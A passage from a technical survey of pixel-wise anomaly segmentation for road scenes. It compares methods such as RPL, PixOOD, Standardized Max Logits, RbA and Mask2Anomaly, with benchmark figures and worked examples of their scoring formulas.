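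On Lost and Found, DenseHybrid's AuPRC fell only moderately with distance, from 90.7% for objects 5 to 10 metres away to 82.1% at 45 to 50 metres, but its FPR95 rose from 0.3% to 6.3%. Maximum logit's AuPRC stayed between 70% and 78% over the whole range.

DenseHybrid reached 78.0% and 87.1% on the two SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks, but that version also trained on street scenes from two more varied datasets, Vistas and WildDash2. A version with a different network and street scenes only from Cityscapes scored 42.1% and 80.8%. The variety of known scenes in training may therefore matter as much for detecting anomalies as the choice of score.

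### Residual Pattern Learning

Training a network to reject can make it worse at recognising known classes. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Residual Pattern Learning for Pixel-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Segmentation*, avoid this by freezing the original network and attaching a separate module, RPL. The module takes features from the middle of the network and computes a correction. The network's final classifier then runs twice:

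- on the original features, to get the class of each pixel
- on the original features plus the correction, to get the energy that serves as the anomaly score

On street pixels, the module learns to leave the classifier's output unchanged. On pasted objects, it learns to raise the energy to at least zero, which requires every logit to be negative. Liu and colleagues also train the module to give all stand-in pixels similar features, whether the object sits in a pasted street scene or in its own COCO photograph, so that it can recognise unknown objects outside German cities. This step raised AuPRC on Road Anomaly from 63.0% to 71.6% and cut FPR95 from 30.7% to 17.7%.

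They compared the four methods using the same type of network. The first three columns are AuPRC on the test images, and the last is the change in mean IoU on Cityscapes:

| Method | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 | Fishyscapes Lost & Found | Known classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximized entropy | 85.5% | 85.1% | 30.0% | −0.95 points |
| PEBAL | 49.1% | 5.0% | 44.2% | −1.27 points |
| DenseHybrid | 42.1% | 80.8% | 43.9% | Not given |
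| RPL | 83.5% | 85.9% | 54.0% | No change |

RPL is the only one of the four without a bad result on any of the three sets. Its design also helps other training methods. When Liu and colleagues trained RPL's module with PEBAL's loss, AuPRC on 30 obstacle validation images rose from about 10% to 84%, so the pasted objects alone can't explain PEBAL's failure there.

Freezing the network preserves its class labels, but thresholding the pixel scores can still override them. At a threshold of zero, RPL flagged an average of 1,949 out of 1.8 million pixels (about 0.1%) on ordinary Cityscapes images with no pasted objects.

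### Stand-ins that resemble the test objects

All four methods assume that a network trained to reject some objects will also reject others. A benchmark may not test this properly if the stand-ins and the test objects are alike. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk acknowledge that their test data included dogs while their stand-ins included cats. The overlap may be even closer on SegmentMeIfYouCan, whose test objects include elephants and stuffed toys, since COCO has classes for elephants and teddy bears. Shoeb and colleagues warn that networks may overfit to the stand-ins, and note that little research has examined how to choose them. In *PixOOD*, Vojíř, Šochman and Matas (2025) argue against using stand-ins at all, because choosing them means assuming what anomalies look like, which contradicts the meaning of "anomaly".

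Tian and colleagues tested in two ways whether PEBAL only recognises the kinds of object it was trained on. First, they excluded COCO images with objects that appear in their test sets, and PEBAL still did well on Lost and Found. Second, they repeated the training with stand-ins for unknown objects from one randomly chosen COCO class, such as dining tables, laptops or clocks. AuPRC on Fishyscapes Lost & Found averaged 53.6% over six random choices, compared with 57.9% when they used three quarters of the classes. A network that had learned only to recognise laptops would not find lost cargo, so PEBAL must have learned something more general.

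PEBAL may still have partly learned to detect pasting, although the objects in Lost and Found were really on the road. Its result on RoadObstacle21 is a stronger reason for doubt, because it shows that success with arbitrary stand-ins on one set of streets did not carry over to others.

Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, accept that stand-ins are imperfect and try to limit the damage. They freeze a segmentation network and train a small classifier on its features to separate street pixels from pasted objects. If the two groups are equally common, the classifier's probability P_out gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the features are for a stand-in than for a known class:

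ratio = P_out / (1 − P_out)

An ordinary classifier can be very confident about features unlike any in its training data. To prevent this, Hölle and colleagues have the classifier output two amounts of evidence, e_in for "known" and e_out for "unknown", and add 1 to each before computing the probability:

P_out = (e_out + 1) / (e_in + e_out + 2)

A familiar pixel might have evidence of 100 for known and 1 for unknown, and an unfamiliar one 0.1 and 0.001. The proportions are the same, so softmax would give both a P_out of 1%. The new formula gives 2% for the familiar pixel and 48% for the unfamiliar one, because there is almost no evidence about the unfamiliar pixel. The method can therefore flag an object that resembles neither the streets nor the stand-ins, though it may also flag rare known objects if training has not produced enough evidence for them.

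The method averaged an AuPRC of 90.9% and an FPR95 of 2.5% over five test sets, and beat the same classifier without the evidence formula. It leaves the original segmentation unchanged.

### Modelling known classes in pretrained features

Another solution to the stand-in problem is to use none and describe the known classes more precisely. This has become more practical with large vision models such as DINOv2, which learned general visual features from a huge collection of unlabelled images.

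Better features improve the simple scores. Shoeb and colleagues trained a segmentation network on top of DINOv2 and measured a maximum-logit AuPRC of 42.7% on RoadObstacle21. Outlier exposure still made a large difference, with maximized entropy reaching 81.5% on the same features.

PixOOD uses the features differently. It divides the image into small patches, and a frozen DINOv2 model describes each patch with 1,024 numbers. The method then works as follows:

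1. A small network, trained on the known classes, computes a logit for each class.
2. For each class, a clustering step finds a set of typical feature vectors. A single average would not do, because a car's wheel and its windscreen look nothing alike.
3. Each patch becomes a point with two coordinates: its logit and its distance to the nearest typical vector.
4. PixOOD fits a bell-shaped distribution to the points from the training data. For unknown objects, it assumes a very broad distribution centred on zero.
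5. The ratio of the two densities at a point shows which distribution fits better. PixOOD converts this ratio into a score between 0 and 1.

The threshold on this score determines how much of the known training data the method rejects, which is 5% at 0.95 and 1% at 0.99. No other method described so far gives a known rejection rate without further calibration. However, even a 1% false positive rate is high when obstacles are small, so a vehicle would need a threshold above 0.99. These rates apply to data like the training images, and snow or a new camera could change them.

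Vojíř and colleagues offer two versions of PixOOD. One fits a separate model to each class, so a developer who only cares about obstacles can test each patch against road alone. The other fits a single model to all known classes, which works better when anomalies anywhere in the scene matter. In the comparison by Shoeb and colleagues, PixOOD reached an AuPRC of 88.9% on RoadObstacle21 and 85.1% on Lost and Found without any stand-ins, while maximized entropy scored 85.1% and 77.9%. Outlier exposure is therefore unnecessary for a high score on road obstacles, at least with features as good as DINOv2's.

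### Methods without extra training

Some recent methods skip even the small amount of training that PixOOD needs. In *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation with Foundation Models*, Nayal, Salloum and colleagues (2025) used InternImage, a large vision model already trained to segment Cityscapes. Their method sorts each image's features into five clusters and flags a cluster if more than 30% of its pixels have a maximum logit below 1.5. On Road Anomaly, it reached an AuPRC of 50.0% and an FPR95 of 61.6%, which they say is not close to the best results. Their comparison includes another method that needs no extra training, which measures the distance from each pixel to the most similar stored training features. It reached an AuPRC of 85.6% and an FPR95 of 9.8%, so the low score is more likely due to the simple clustering than to the lack of training.

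*Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Varghese, Hueger and Maag, 2026) uses SAM 2, a general model that outlines whatever region the user indicates, instead of a driving network. The method marks three points low in the image as road and two points higher up as not road, and draws a box around the bottom 70% of the image. SAM 2 returns a logit for each pixel, which the method converts to a probability of road. The anomaly score is one minus that probability. A second model estimates depth, which helps remove flat false alarms such as manhole covers.

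The result depends heavily on the prompt. On Lost and Found, one point gave an AuPRC of 4.5%, all five points gave 24.5%, and adding the box raised it to 71.1%. The fixed positions assume a typical forward-facing camera, and an obstacle close to the car can cover one of the points that should mark road.

On the official test sets, the method reached 71.5% on Lost and Found and 51.3% on RoadObstacle21, but only 14.6% on RoadAnomaly21, about chance level. Varghese and colleagues explain that they designed it only for obstacles on the road. It gives higher scores to everything that is not road, including houses and parked cars, so it can't separate known objects from unknown ones. It may still be useful as an independent check on whether the lane is clear.

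### Retraining, outlier data and known-class accuracy

The methods differ in what a developer has to supply and in what happens to an existing segmentation network:

| Method | Extra training | Stand-ins | Known classes before rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit, energy | None | No | Unchanged |
| Maximized entropy | Whole network | Yes | About 1 point lower, 4 on a weaker network |
| PEBAL | Last block | Yes | 0.2 to 1.3 points lower |
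| DenseHybrid | Whole network and a small added output | Yes | 2 points lower on StreetHazards |
| RPL | Separate module | Yes | Unchanged |
| Likelihood ratio with uncertainty | Small separate classifier | Yes | Unchanged |
| PixOOD | Small network and typical vectors on DINOv2 | No | Unchanged if it runs beside the existing network |
| SAM 2 with depth | None | No | Unchanged, but gives no classes itself |

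Maximum logit and energy add almost no computation and are a sensible baseline, but they score too low on unfamiliar streets to be used alone. Freezing the segmentation network avoids the one-point loss of accuracy, and it also helps a team that has already tested the network thoroughly. Retraining can change the label of any pixel, so the team would have to repeat those tests, while RPL or a separate classifier leaves the original output unchanged.

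Whether to use stand-ins for unknown objects depends more on the objects the vehicle will meet. Stand-ins are easy to obtain, and they greatly improved the entropy score on the same network. PixOOD does not require guessing what unknown objects look like, but the vehicle has to run a large vision model, and the false alarm rate is reliable only to the extent that the training scenes match the road.

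## Removing false alarms at boundaries and in ambiguous regions

Many false alarms occur where two known classes meet. A pixel on a kerb may cover some road and some sidewalk, so the network gives both classes a high logit and softmax splits the probability between them. Uncertainty scores then rise, although nothing unknown is there. A kerb 1,000 pixels long with an uncertain band five pixels wide produces 5,000 suspicious pixels, more than twice the area of an average obstacle in RoadObstacle21.

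Entropy ranks the kerb above the mattress, as it did the edge of the parked car in the earlier example. Suppose the classes are road, sidewalk and car, and the kerb pixel has logits of 7, 7 and 0 while the mattress pixel has 1, −2 and −3. The kerb's entropy is then 0.63 of the maximum, and the mattress's is 0.25.

### Ambiguous input and missing knowledge

In their survey, Shoeb and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from the input, such as sensor noise or a pixel that covers two surfaces, and more training data does not reduce it. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from gaps in what the network has learned, and more data can reduce it. Uncertainty about the kerb is aleatoric, while uncertainty about the mattress is epistemic. The entropy of a single network does not distinguish between the two.

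An *ensemble*, a group of networks trained separately for the same task, can in principle tell them apart:

entropy of the average prediction = disagreement between the networks + average entropy of each network

The disagreement term, or mutual information, measures epistemic uncertainty. Suppose both networks in a two-network ensemble give 50% to road and 50% to sidewalk at the kerb. The average prediction has an entropy of 0.693, and so does each network, so the disagreement is zero. On the mattress, one network gives 98% to road and 2% to car, and the other does the reverse. The average prediction still has an entropy of 0.693, but each network's entropy is only 0.098, so the disagreement is 0.595.

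The benchmark results are much worse than this example suggests. On RoadObstacle21, the ensemble had an AuPRC of 1.1% and an FPR95 of 77%. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times with random parts switched off, had 4.9% and 50%. Both did worse than maximum softmax, which needs only one run. Shoeb and colleagues describe the ensemble's score as the entropy of the average prediction, so the result does not show how well disagreement among its members would work alone. They cite evidence that this disagreement can capture epistemic uncertainty, but add that the two kinds of uncertainty are strongly correlated in practice and hard to separate.

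Outlier exposure trains a network to spread its probability across classes when it sees stand-ins for unknown objects. The network learns to treat these stand-ins as ambiguous, which makes entropy a more reliable sign of an unknown object. Shoeb and colleagues ask whether the stand-ins still count as unknown after this training.

### Evidential learning

Evidential learning tries to separate ambiguity from missing knowledge in a single run. The network outputs an amount of evidence e_k for each class, which cannot be negative. One option is to use the logit and replace negative values with zero. With C classes,

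S = Σ_k (e_k + 1)

p_k = (e_k + 1) / S

U = C / S

where p_k is the probability of class k and U is the uncertainty due to missing evidence. The kerb's evidence is 7, 7 and 0, so S is 17 and U is 0.18. The mattress has evidence of only 1, 0 and 0, so S is 4 and U is 0.75. U therefore ranks the mattress as more suspicious, while the kerb's even split still shows in its probabilities. The classifier by Hölle and colleagues applies the same principle to just two classes, known and unknown.

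The formula helps only if the network produces little evidence for unfamiliar objects, and its training images may contain no such objects. The usual squared-error loss also encourages near-certain predictions. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Wasserstein-Based Evidential Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, Brosch, Eldesokey and colleagues (2026) tested a loss based on the Wasserstein distance, which measures the least effort needed to turn one probability distribution into another by moving probability between classes. They treated all classes as equally far apart, which reduces the basic loss to one minus the probability of the correct class. They also tried second- and third-order versions, which put more weight on large errors, and kept some of the squared-error loss for stability.

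They compared a second-order version on the DeepLabV3+ network with seven other uncertainty scores, including entropy:

| Test set | AuPRC: entropy | AuPRC: evidential | FPR95: entropy | FPR95: evidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 47.1% | 62.9% | 21.6% | 49.0% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 28.4% | 7.1% | 26.7% | 53.9% |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 15.8% | 18.0% | 36.1% | 44.3% |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 30.0% | 57.9% | 73.0% | 51.7% |

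The gain on RoadAnomaly21 is large. Brosch and colleagues conclude that their method also made clear gains on RoadObstacle21, but five of the seven other scores had a higher AuPRC there. Accuracy on known classes fell, with mean IoU on Cityscapes dropping from 80% to between 51% and 63%, depending on how the team weighted the losses.

SegFormer, a transformer network, dropped only from 84.0% to 80.5%. Its best versions reached an AuPRC of 64.5% on RoadAnomaly21 and 42.1% on RoadObstacle21. At first, about 12% of SegFormer's pixels had only negative logits, so they received no evidence and maximum uncertainty, even where the predicted class was valid. A smooth function that turns every logit into some positive evidence fixed this. An evidential score therefore depends on the scale of a network's logits, and a developer who changes the network has to check the score again.

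### Standardized Max Logits

The maximum logit ranks the kerb and the mattress correctly in the example, but real boundary pixels often have lower logits than the pixels around them. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Standardized Max Logits*, also found that each class has its own typical range. An unknown object labelled as road can have a higher maximum logit than an ordinary pixel of a train. Their method corrects both problems without retraining the network:

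1. **Standardize by predicted class.** From the training images, compute the mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c of the maximum logit over all pixels that the network labels as class c. For a new pixel with maximum logit L and predicted class c, compute (L − μ_c) / σ_c.
2. **Suppress boundaries.** Mark every pixel within 8 pixels of a change in predicted class. Replace the value of a marked pixel with the average of the unmarked pixels in the 3 × 3 square around it. Repeat with distances of 6, 4 and 2 pixels, so that values spread from the inside of each region towards its edge.
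3. **Smooth.** Replace each value with a weighted average over a 7 × 7 grid of points spaced 6 pixels apart. The wide spacing brings in values from beyond the boundary.
4. **Reverse the sign**, so that a higher score means a more suspicious pixel.

As an example of the first step, suppose the maximum logit has a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2 for road, and a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for train. A cardboard box that the network labels as road has a maximum logit of 7, and an ordinary train pixel has 5. The train pixel looks more suspicious because its maximum logit is lower. After standardizing, the train pixel scores 0 and the box scores (7 − 12) / 2 = −2.5, so the box looks more suspicious.

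Jung and colleagues measured the contribution of each step on the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images:

| Version | AuPRC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 18.8% | 38.1% |
| Standardized | 27.6% | 15.5% |
| Standardized, boundaries suppressed | 31.6% | 14.6% |
| Standardized, smoothed | 36.0% | 15.7% |
| All steps | 36.6% | 14.5% |

Standardizing accounts for nearly all of the drop in false positives. Smoothing improves AuPRC more than boundary suppression does, but on its own it slightly raises FPR95, probably because it spreads high scores from the boundaries into neighboring regions. The order of the steps also matters, because averaging before standardizing mixes values from classes with different ranges. Applying suppression and smoothing to the plain maximum logit lowered AuPRC by 1.5 points and raised FPR95 by 2.6.

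The effect on known classes is even clearer. With thresholds set to catch 95% of the unknown pixels, mean IoU on ordinary Cityscapes images fell from 80% to 19% with maximum softmax and to 26% with the maximum logit, because both methods flagged so much of the known scene as unknown. With all the steps, it was still 69%. The procedure raised the running time from 61 to 75 milliseconds per image on a desktop graphics card.

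The improvement was smaller on unfamiliar streets. On Road Anomaly, AuPRC rose only from 24.4% to 25.8%, although FPR95 fell from 65% to 50%. The means and standard deviations come from Cityscapes, so they may not suit other scenes.

Jung and colleagues warn that smoothing might remove obstacles as small as noise. In each pixel's new score, the central point has a weight of about 16%, and the other points are at least 6 pixels away. For an obstacle up to 6 pixels wide and high, the remaining 84% therefore comes from its surroundings. Boundary suppression does little to protect such an obstacle. If the network gives it a different class from the road, an obstacle 10 pixels wide is marked entirely as boundary until the third round, and one 4 pixels wide is marked entirely as boundary in every round.

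### Meta-classification of flagged patches

Another approach is to let the network raise false alarms and then judge each flagged patch as a whole. Chan and colleagues combined this *meta-classification* with entropy maximization, which makes a network more sensitive to unknown objects but can also raise the entropy of known ones. Their method groups neighbouring flagged pixels into patches and summarizes each patch's softmax output with measures such as entropy. A logistic regression then uses these measures to estimate whether the patch is a false alarm, and the method deletes it if so. *Detecting and Learning the Unknown in Semantic Segmentation* (2022) defines a false alarm here as a patch that does not overlap any true object.

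The classifier is small and leaves the segmentation network unchanged, but it needs its own training data. *Neural Network Meta Classifier* (2024) describes how to build this data from predicted patches and the true outlines of unknown objects. A developer therefore needs images with labelled unknown objects, and the classifier may learn only what false alarms look like on the streets in those images.

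Chan and colleagues found that most of the deleted patches were small, partly because the team counted even a single wrong pixel as a false object. A distant obstacle also produces a small patch, which gives the classifier few pixels to use. Meta-classification can delete such an obstacle, and it cannot restore one that the first threshold missed.

### Scoring segments instead of pixels

A method can also outline the regions first and give each one a single score. Shoeb, Nayal and colleagues, in *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios*, published in 2025, did this with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), the predecessor of SAM 2. The method works as follows:

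1. Place a regular grid of points over the image and have SAM outline the region around each point.
2. Discard duplicates, poor outlines and regions outside the area of interest.
3. Describe each remaining region with 2,048 numbers from inside SAM.
4. Compare it with 10,000 stored examples of free road and 10,000 of obstacles, all from a test vehicle.
5. Average its similarity to the five closest examples in each group. If the obstacle average is at least as high as the road average, report an obstacle.

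This comparison fixes the threshold at a ratio of one, so nobody has to tune it on test labels. This threshold treats road and obstacles as equally likely, although obstacles are rare. For safety reasons, the team accepted the resulting bias towards reporting obstacles.

On Lost and Found, the average PPV was 95.9%, so nearly all the pixels in a typical reported patch belonged to an obstacle. The component F1 was 72.6%, compared with 61.8% for the next best method it was compared with. But the average sIoU was only 49.7%, because SAM did not outline some obstacles separately. Small obstacles can lie between the grid points, and the method then treats them as road. This affected more than 5% of the obstacles, which confirms the earlier explanation for the method's FPR95 of 100%. A finer grid might catch more of them but would take longer to run. The team also considered placing points only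 where a segmentation network is uncertain, but this would miss obstacles that the network confidently labels as road.

### Filtering with detected boxes

*OoDDINO* and *Beyond Pixel Uncertainty* use an object detector to decide where to trust a high pixel score. A good detector should not draw a box around a kerb, because a kerb is not an object.

Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *OoDDINO*, first tried the simplest version of this idea. They kept RPL's pixel scores inside the boxes and treated everything outside as known. This performed worse than RPL alone. On Road Anomaly, AuPRC fell from 71.6% to 63.3% and FPR95 rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, because the detector missed some objects and boxed others wrongly.

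Their full method feeds maps of the segmentation network's uncertainty to the detector as additional input. It also learns separate thresholds for pixels inside and outside the boxes, so a strong score outside a box can still count. With both changes, AuPRC rose to 87.1% and FPR95 fell to 4.8%. On RoadObstacle21, the component F1 rose from 56.6% to 86.5%. But when Liu and colleagues added the method to RbA, a stronger pixel score, AuPRC on RoadAnomaly21 fell from 90.9% to 85.6%.

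The detector's average precision on the obstacle images was 0.87 for large objects but only 0.47 for small ones. The complete system has 660 million parameters, compared with 168 million for RPL, and processes 3.5 images per second instead of 4.6. At 3.5 images per second, a car travelling at 120 km/h moves about 9.5 metres between images.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pixel Uncertainty*, start with a detector that boxes all objects and then remove the boxes around known classes. One version of their method, DetSeg, uses the remaining boxes to filter another method's pixel scores. A second version passes the boxes to a segmentation model that outlines the object in each one, which avoids searching for a pixel threshold. The method also matches results between video frames so that they change less suddenly. Zhu and colleagues report reducing FPR95 by up to 37.45%, so filtering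 by boxes can work if the detector is good enough.

Filtering by predicted class label requires less computation. *Mask2Anomaly* (Rai, Cermelli and colleagues, 2023) sets the anomaly score to zero wherever the network predicts scenery other than road, such as buildings or vegetation. This removes many false alarms along edges, but also any unknown object that the network misclassifies as a wall. The filter supplements the paper's main method for handling noisy pixel scores, which is to classify whole masks from the start.

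### Testing for lost small obstacles

All these repairs are risky for small obstacles, which consist mostly of boundary pixels. In a square obstacle 100 pixels wide, 8% of the pixels lie within two pixels of the edge. The share is 64% at a width of 10 pixels and 96% at a width of 5.

Pixel scores give more weight to large objects, so they may not show that a repair has erased small obstacles. The method may still reach 95% recall, and its FPR95 may even improve because the repair also removes false alarms.

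To check whether a repair removes real obstacles, a tester can count the detected obstacles before and after it, grouped by size or distance, and list those with no flagged pixels. The benchmark's filter for small patches has to be off, or it may delete the same obstacles in both runs. A high PPV with a much lower sIoU, as in the SAM results on Lost and Found, is another reason to look for missing objects.

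## Classifying whole masks and keeping what every known class rejects

The repairs described so far start from noisy pixel scores. A mask-classification network instead divides the image into regions, or *masks*, and predicts one set of class probabilities for each. The pixels of a mattress then tend to get similar scores, because they fall inside or outside the same masks.

### How Mask2Former segments an image

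Most methods of this kind build on Mask2Former. Nayal, Yavuz and colleagues (2022), in *RbA*, describe its steps:

1. A backbone network extracts features from the image, and a *pixel decoder* turns them into a detailed map with one feature vector per position.
2. The network starts with 100 *queries*, vectors that it learned in training and that are the same for every image. A *transformer decoder* updates each query with information from the image and from the other queries.
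3. Each updated query produces a mask. The network multiplies the query with every feature vector and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. This number, the *membership*, measures how strongly a pixel belongs to the mask.
4. Each query also produces a softmax over the known classes and one extra class, "no object".

During training, an algorithm pairs each labelled region with the query that fits it best. The paired queries learn to predict the shape and class of their regions, and the others learn to predict "no object". A "no object" prediction means only that the query is not needed for that image, so it does not indicate an unknown object.

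To get back to pixels, the network combines the masks. With M_n as the pixel's membership in mask n and P_n(k) as the probability that mask n belongs to class k, the pixel's score for class k is

L_k = Σ_n P_n(k) · M_n

The network then labels the pixel with the highest-scoring class. "No object" gets no score, so a mask whose class probability is mostly on "no object" adds little to any class's score. Papers call the score L_k a logit, although it can't be negative.

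### The RbA score

RbA stands for "Rejected by All". Nayal and colleagues treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question and use the function tanh to turn L_k into a value between 0 and 1, which they read as the probability of a yes. A pixel can belong to only one class, so they add up these probabilities. What remains is the probability that the pixel belongs to none of them:

p(unknown) = 1 − Σ_k tanh(L_k)

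The constant 1 does not affect the ranking of pixels, so they drop it:

RbA = −Σ_k tanh(L_k)

Take an invented image with three masks and three pixels:

| Mask | Class probabilities | Membership: asphalt | Membership: kerb | Membership: mattress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% road, 2% no object | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 98% sidewalk, 2% no object | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 10% car, 90% no object | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |

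The asphalt pixel's score for road is 0.98 × 0.99, or 0.97. The other scores follow in the same way:

| Pixel | L: road | L: sidewalk | L: car | Maximum logit | RbA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.97 | −0.76 |
| Kerb | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.00 | −0.49 | −0.91 |
| Mattress | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.09 | −0.09 | −0.16 |

With maximum logit, the kerb scores about halfway between the asphalt and the mattress. RbA adds the kerb's two half scores, which makes the kerb look even more familiar than the asphalt. Mask 3 covers the mattress well but has almost no probability for any known class, so the mattress stands out with both methods.

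The result is not a reliable probability. Since tanh(1) is only 0.76, the formula gives the asphalt pixel a 24% chance of being unknown.

### Queries as one-versus-all classifiers

Nayal and colleagues expected each query to behave like a one-versus-all classifier, which separates one class from everything else. They expected this because all the road pixels in a training image, for example, form a single region, so the same query can keep getting paired with road and specialize in it.

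To test this, they ran the Cityscapes-trained network on BDD100K, another driving dataset, and counted how often each query predicted each class with high confidence, for example above 98%. For every class, one query dominated. They then kept only this specialist query for each class and measured how well it segmented that class on Cityscapes. Most classes were unaffected, but results dropped for rare ones such as train, truck and bus, whose specialists rely on other queries.

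RbA sums the responses of separate queries and gives a high score where the total is low. Unlike a pixel network's softmax probabilities, these responses can all be low on an unknown object such as a mattress. At a kerb, the road and sidewalk queries both respond moderately, and their sum is close to one full response, so the RbA score can be low. Ambiguous background regions get several weak responses, which also add up.

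The RbA formula itself mainly reduces false alarms. On the same network, without stand-ins for unknown objects, it compares with maximum logit as follows:

| Score | Road Anomaly: AuPRC | Road Anomaly: FPR95 | Fishyscapes Lost & Found: AuPRC | Fishyscapes Lost & Found: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 77.3% | 16.9% | 58.5% | 22.1% |
| RbA | 78.5% | 11.8% | 61.0% | 10.6% |

The network matters much more for AuPRC. These results come from Swin-B, a transformer backbone. RbA's AuPRC on Road Anomaly was 38.1% with the older ResNet-101 and 21.6% with WideResNet-38. The latter is slightly below the 24.4% that Jung and colleagues measured for maximum logit on a pixel network, so switching from pixels to masks is not enough without a strong backbone. Nayal and colleagues also used one transformer decoder layer instead of the usual nine, because extra layers improved the outlines but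 worsened class predictions and anomaly detection.

RbA can also use outlier exposure. The team pasted objects from 300 COCO photographs into street scenes and trained the network to lower all its known-class scores on those objects. They updated only the last layers, which hold 0.21% of the parameters. AuPRC on Road Anomaly rose to 85.4%, while mean IoU on Cityscapes stayed at 82.2%. Training the same layers with PEBAL's loss lowered mean IoU to 75.3%.

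### Mask2Anomaly's attention, training and filter

Rai and colleagues found that plain Mask2Former, with a ResNet-50 backbone and a score of one minus the highest L_k, had an AuPRC of only 10.6% on the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images. They traced part of this poor performance to *masked attention*, in which each decoder layer updates a query using only pixels with a membership of at least 0.5 in the query's current mask. An unknown object outside that mask therefore contributes nothing to the update.

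Their *global masked attention* adds a second update from the pixels outside the mask. It calculates the attention weights for the two areas separately, so they do not compete. Rai and colleagues compared it with masked attention and with *cross-attention*, which draws on all pixels at once:

| Attention | AuPRC | FPR95 | Mean IoU on Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-attention | 20.3% | 89.4% | 76.4% |
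| Masked attention | 10.6% | 89.4% | 77.4% |
| Global masked attention | 32.4% | 26.0% | 80.5% |

Next, they trained the network on street scenes with pasted COCO objects. This *contrastive* training is meant to keep the highest class score high on known pixels and low on pasted ones, with a set margin between the two. AuPRC rose to 69.0%, and FPR95 was 24.1%. Mean IoU fell to 78.9%, still higher than the original network's.

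The last step, the scenery filter described earlier, cut FPR95 to 9.5% and left AuPRC almost unchanged at 69.4%. The paper's formula for this filter removes more than scenery, because it keeps an anomaly score only inside a mask with more than 95% probability for road or a countable object. Taken literally, it would erase the scores of an unknown object that no such mask covers, which is the kind of object RbA is designed to find.

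These figures are probably optimistic, because the team used the same validation images to choose settings such as the margin. On the Fishyscapes Lost & Found test images, AuPRC was 46.0%, though FPR95 was only 4.4%.

Mask2Anomaly seems less sensitive than DenseHybrid to the choice of stand-ins. Rai and colleagues trained each method twice, using a different set of 300 COCO images each time. Across four validation sets, the average standard deviation in AuPRC was 1.6 points for Mask2Anomaly and 5.5 for DenseHybrid. Two sets of stand-ins are too few to be conclusive, but the result suggests that mask methods may depend less on which objects a developer pastes in.

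### EAM and Maskomaly

EAM, by Grcić and colleagues, changes the sum. It adds up the masks instead of the classes, multiplying each membership by the mask's highest known-class probability:

EAM = −Σ_n M_n · max_k P_n(k)

In the example, asphalt and kerb both score −0.98 and the mattress scores −0.16, so EAM treats the kerb much as RbA does, but without tanh. Rai and colleagues blame tanh for RbA's poor object-level results on Lost and Found because the component F1 rose to 40.7% when they replaced RbA's formula with their own. However, they had retrained RbA with a ResNet-50 backbone. Shoeb and colleagues list an F1 of 59.3% for RbA on this benchmark, so tanh does not always cause poor results.

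Maskomaly leaves a trained Mask2Former unchanged and combines two maps. One starts with every pixel marked as suspicious and lowers the score wherever a confident known-class mask covers it. The other raises the score wherever query 31, 32, 49 or 83 responds, because those four queries detected anomalies on validation images. These numbers come from one trained network. Another training run could give them different roles, so a developer would need labelled anomalies to choose new queries.

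### Gaps in the road mask

A training-free method from July 2026 builds on Maskomaly by looking for holes in the road. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* describes these steps:

1. Take the mask of query 20, which consistently covers the road in this network, and keep pixels with a membership above 0.5.
2. Trace the outline of the mask and fill it in to get a solid road polygon.
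3. Mark every part of the polygon that the road mask leaves out as a possible obstacle.
4. Cut out each gap as a small picture and compare it with text descriptions of the 19 Cityscapes classes. The comparison uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with text.
5. If CLIP gives one known class a probability above 80%, set the anomaly score to 0.05. Otherwise, set it to 0.99.
6. Write the confirmed obstacles into Maskomaly's anomaly map.

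A car in the lane also leaves a gap in the road mask, so the method uses a CLIP check to rule it out. But CLIP's softmax, like any closed list of classes, divides all the probability among the listed options, even when none of them fits. The method can therefore add descriptions such as "an unexpected object on the road" for unknown objects to match.

On the Fishyscapes Lost & Found validation images, the road check raised Maskomaly's AuPRC from 17.2% to 67.4%, and the extra descriptions raised it to 75.0%. FPR95 fell from 35.7% to 11.2%. AuPRC rose less on the RoadObstacle21 validation images, from 88.5% to 93.2%, and fell from 94.1% to 92.8% on RoadAnomaly21's ten validation images. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* therefore helps most in scenes with small objects in the lane. It can't find an object that the road mask covers, and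 it may miss one at the edge of the road if the object indents the mask's outline instead of leaving a gap.

### Evidence for each mask in Prior2Former

Schmidt, Körner and colleagues (2025), in *Prior2Former*, combine masks with evidential learning and use no stand-ins. For each pixel and mask, the network outputs evidence α that the pixel belongs to the mask and evidence β that it does not. Both are greater than 1, and together they define a *Beta distribution*, which describes how likely each possible membership value is. The expected membership is

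M = α / (α + β)

Prior2Former scores a pixel by discarding the "no object" masks and selecting the remaining mask with the most evidence α. The uncertainty is minus the product of the pixel's membership in that mask and the mask's highest class probability. A road pixel with α = 30, β = 1.5 and a class probability of 98% scores −0.93. An unfamiliar pixel with α = 1.2, β = 1.8 and a class probability of 70% scores −0.28.

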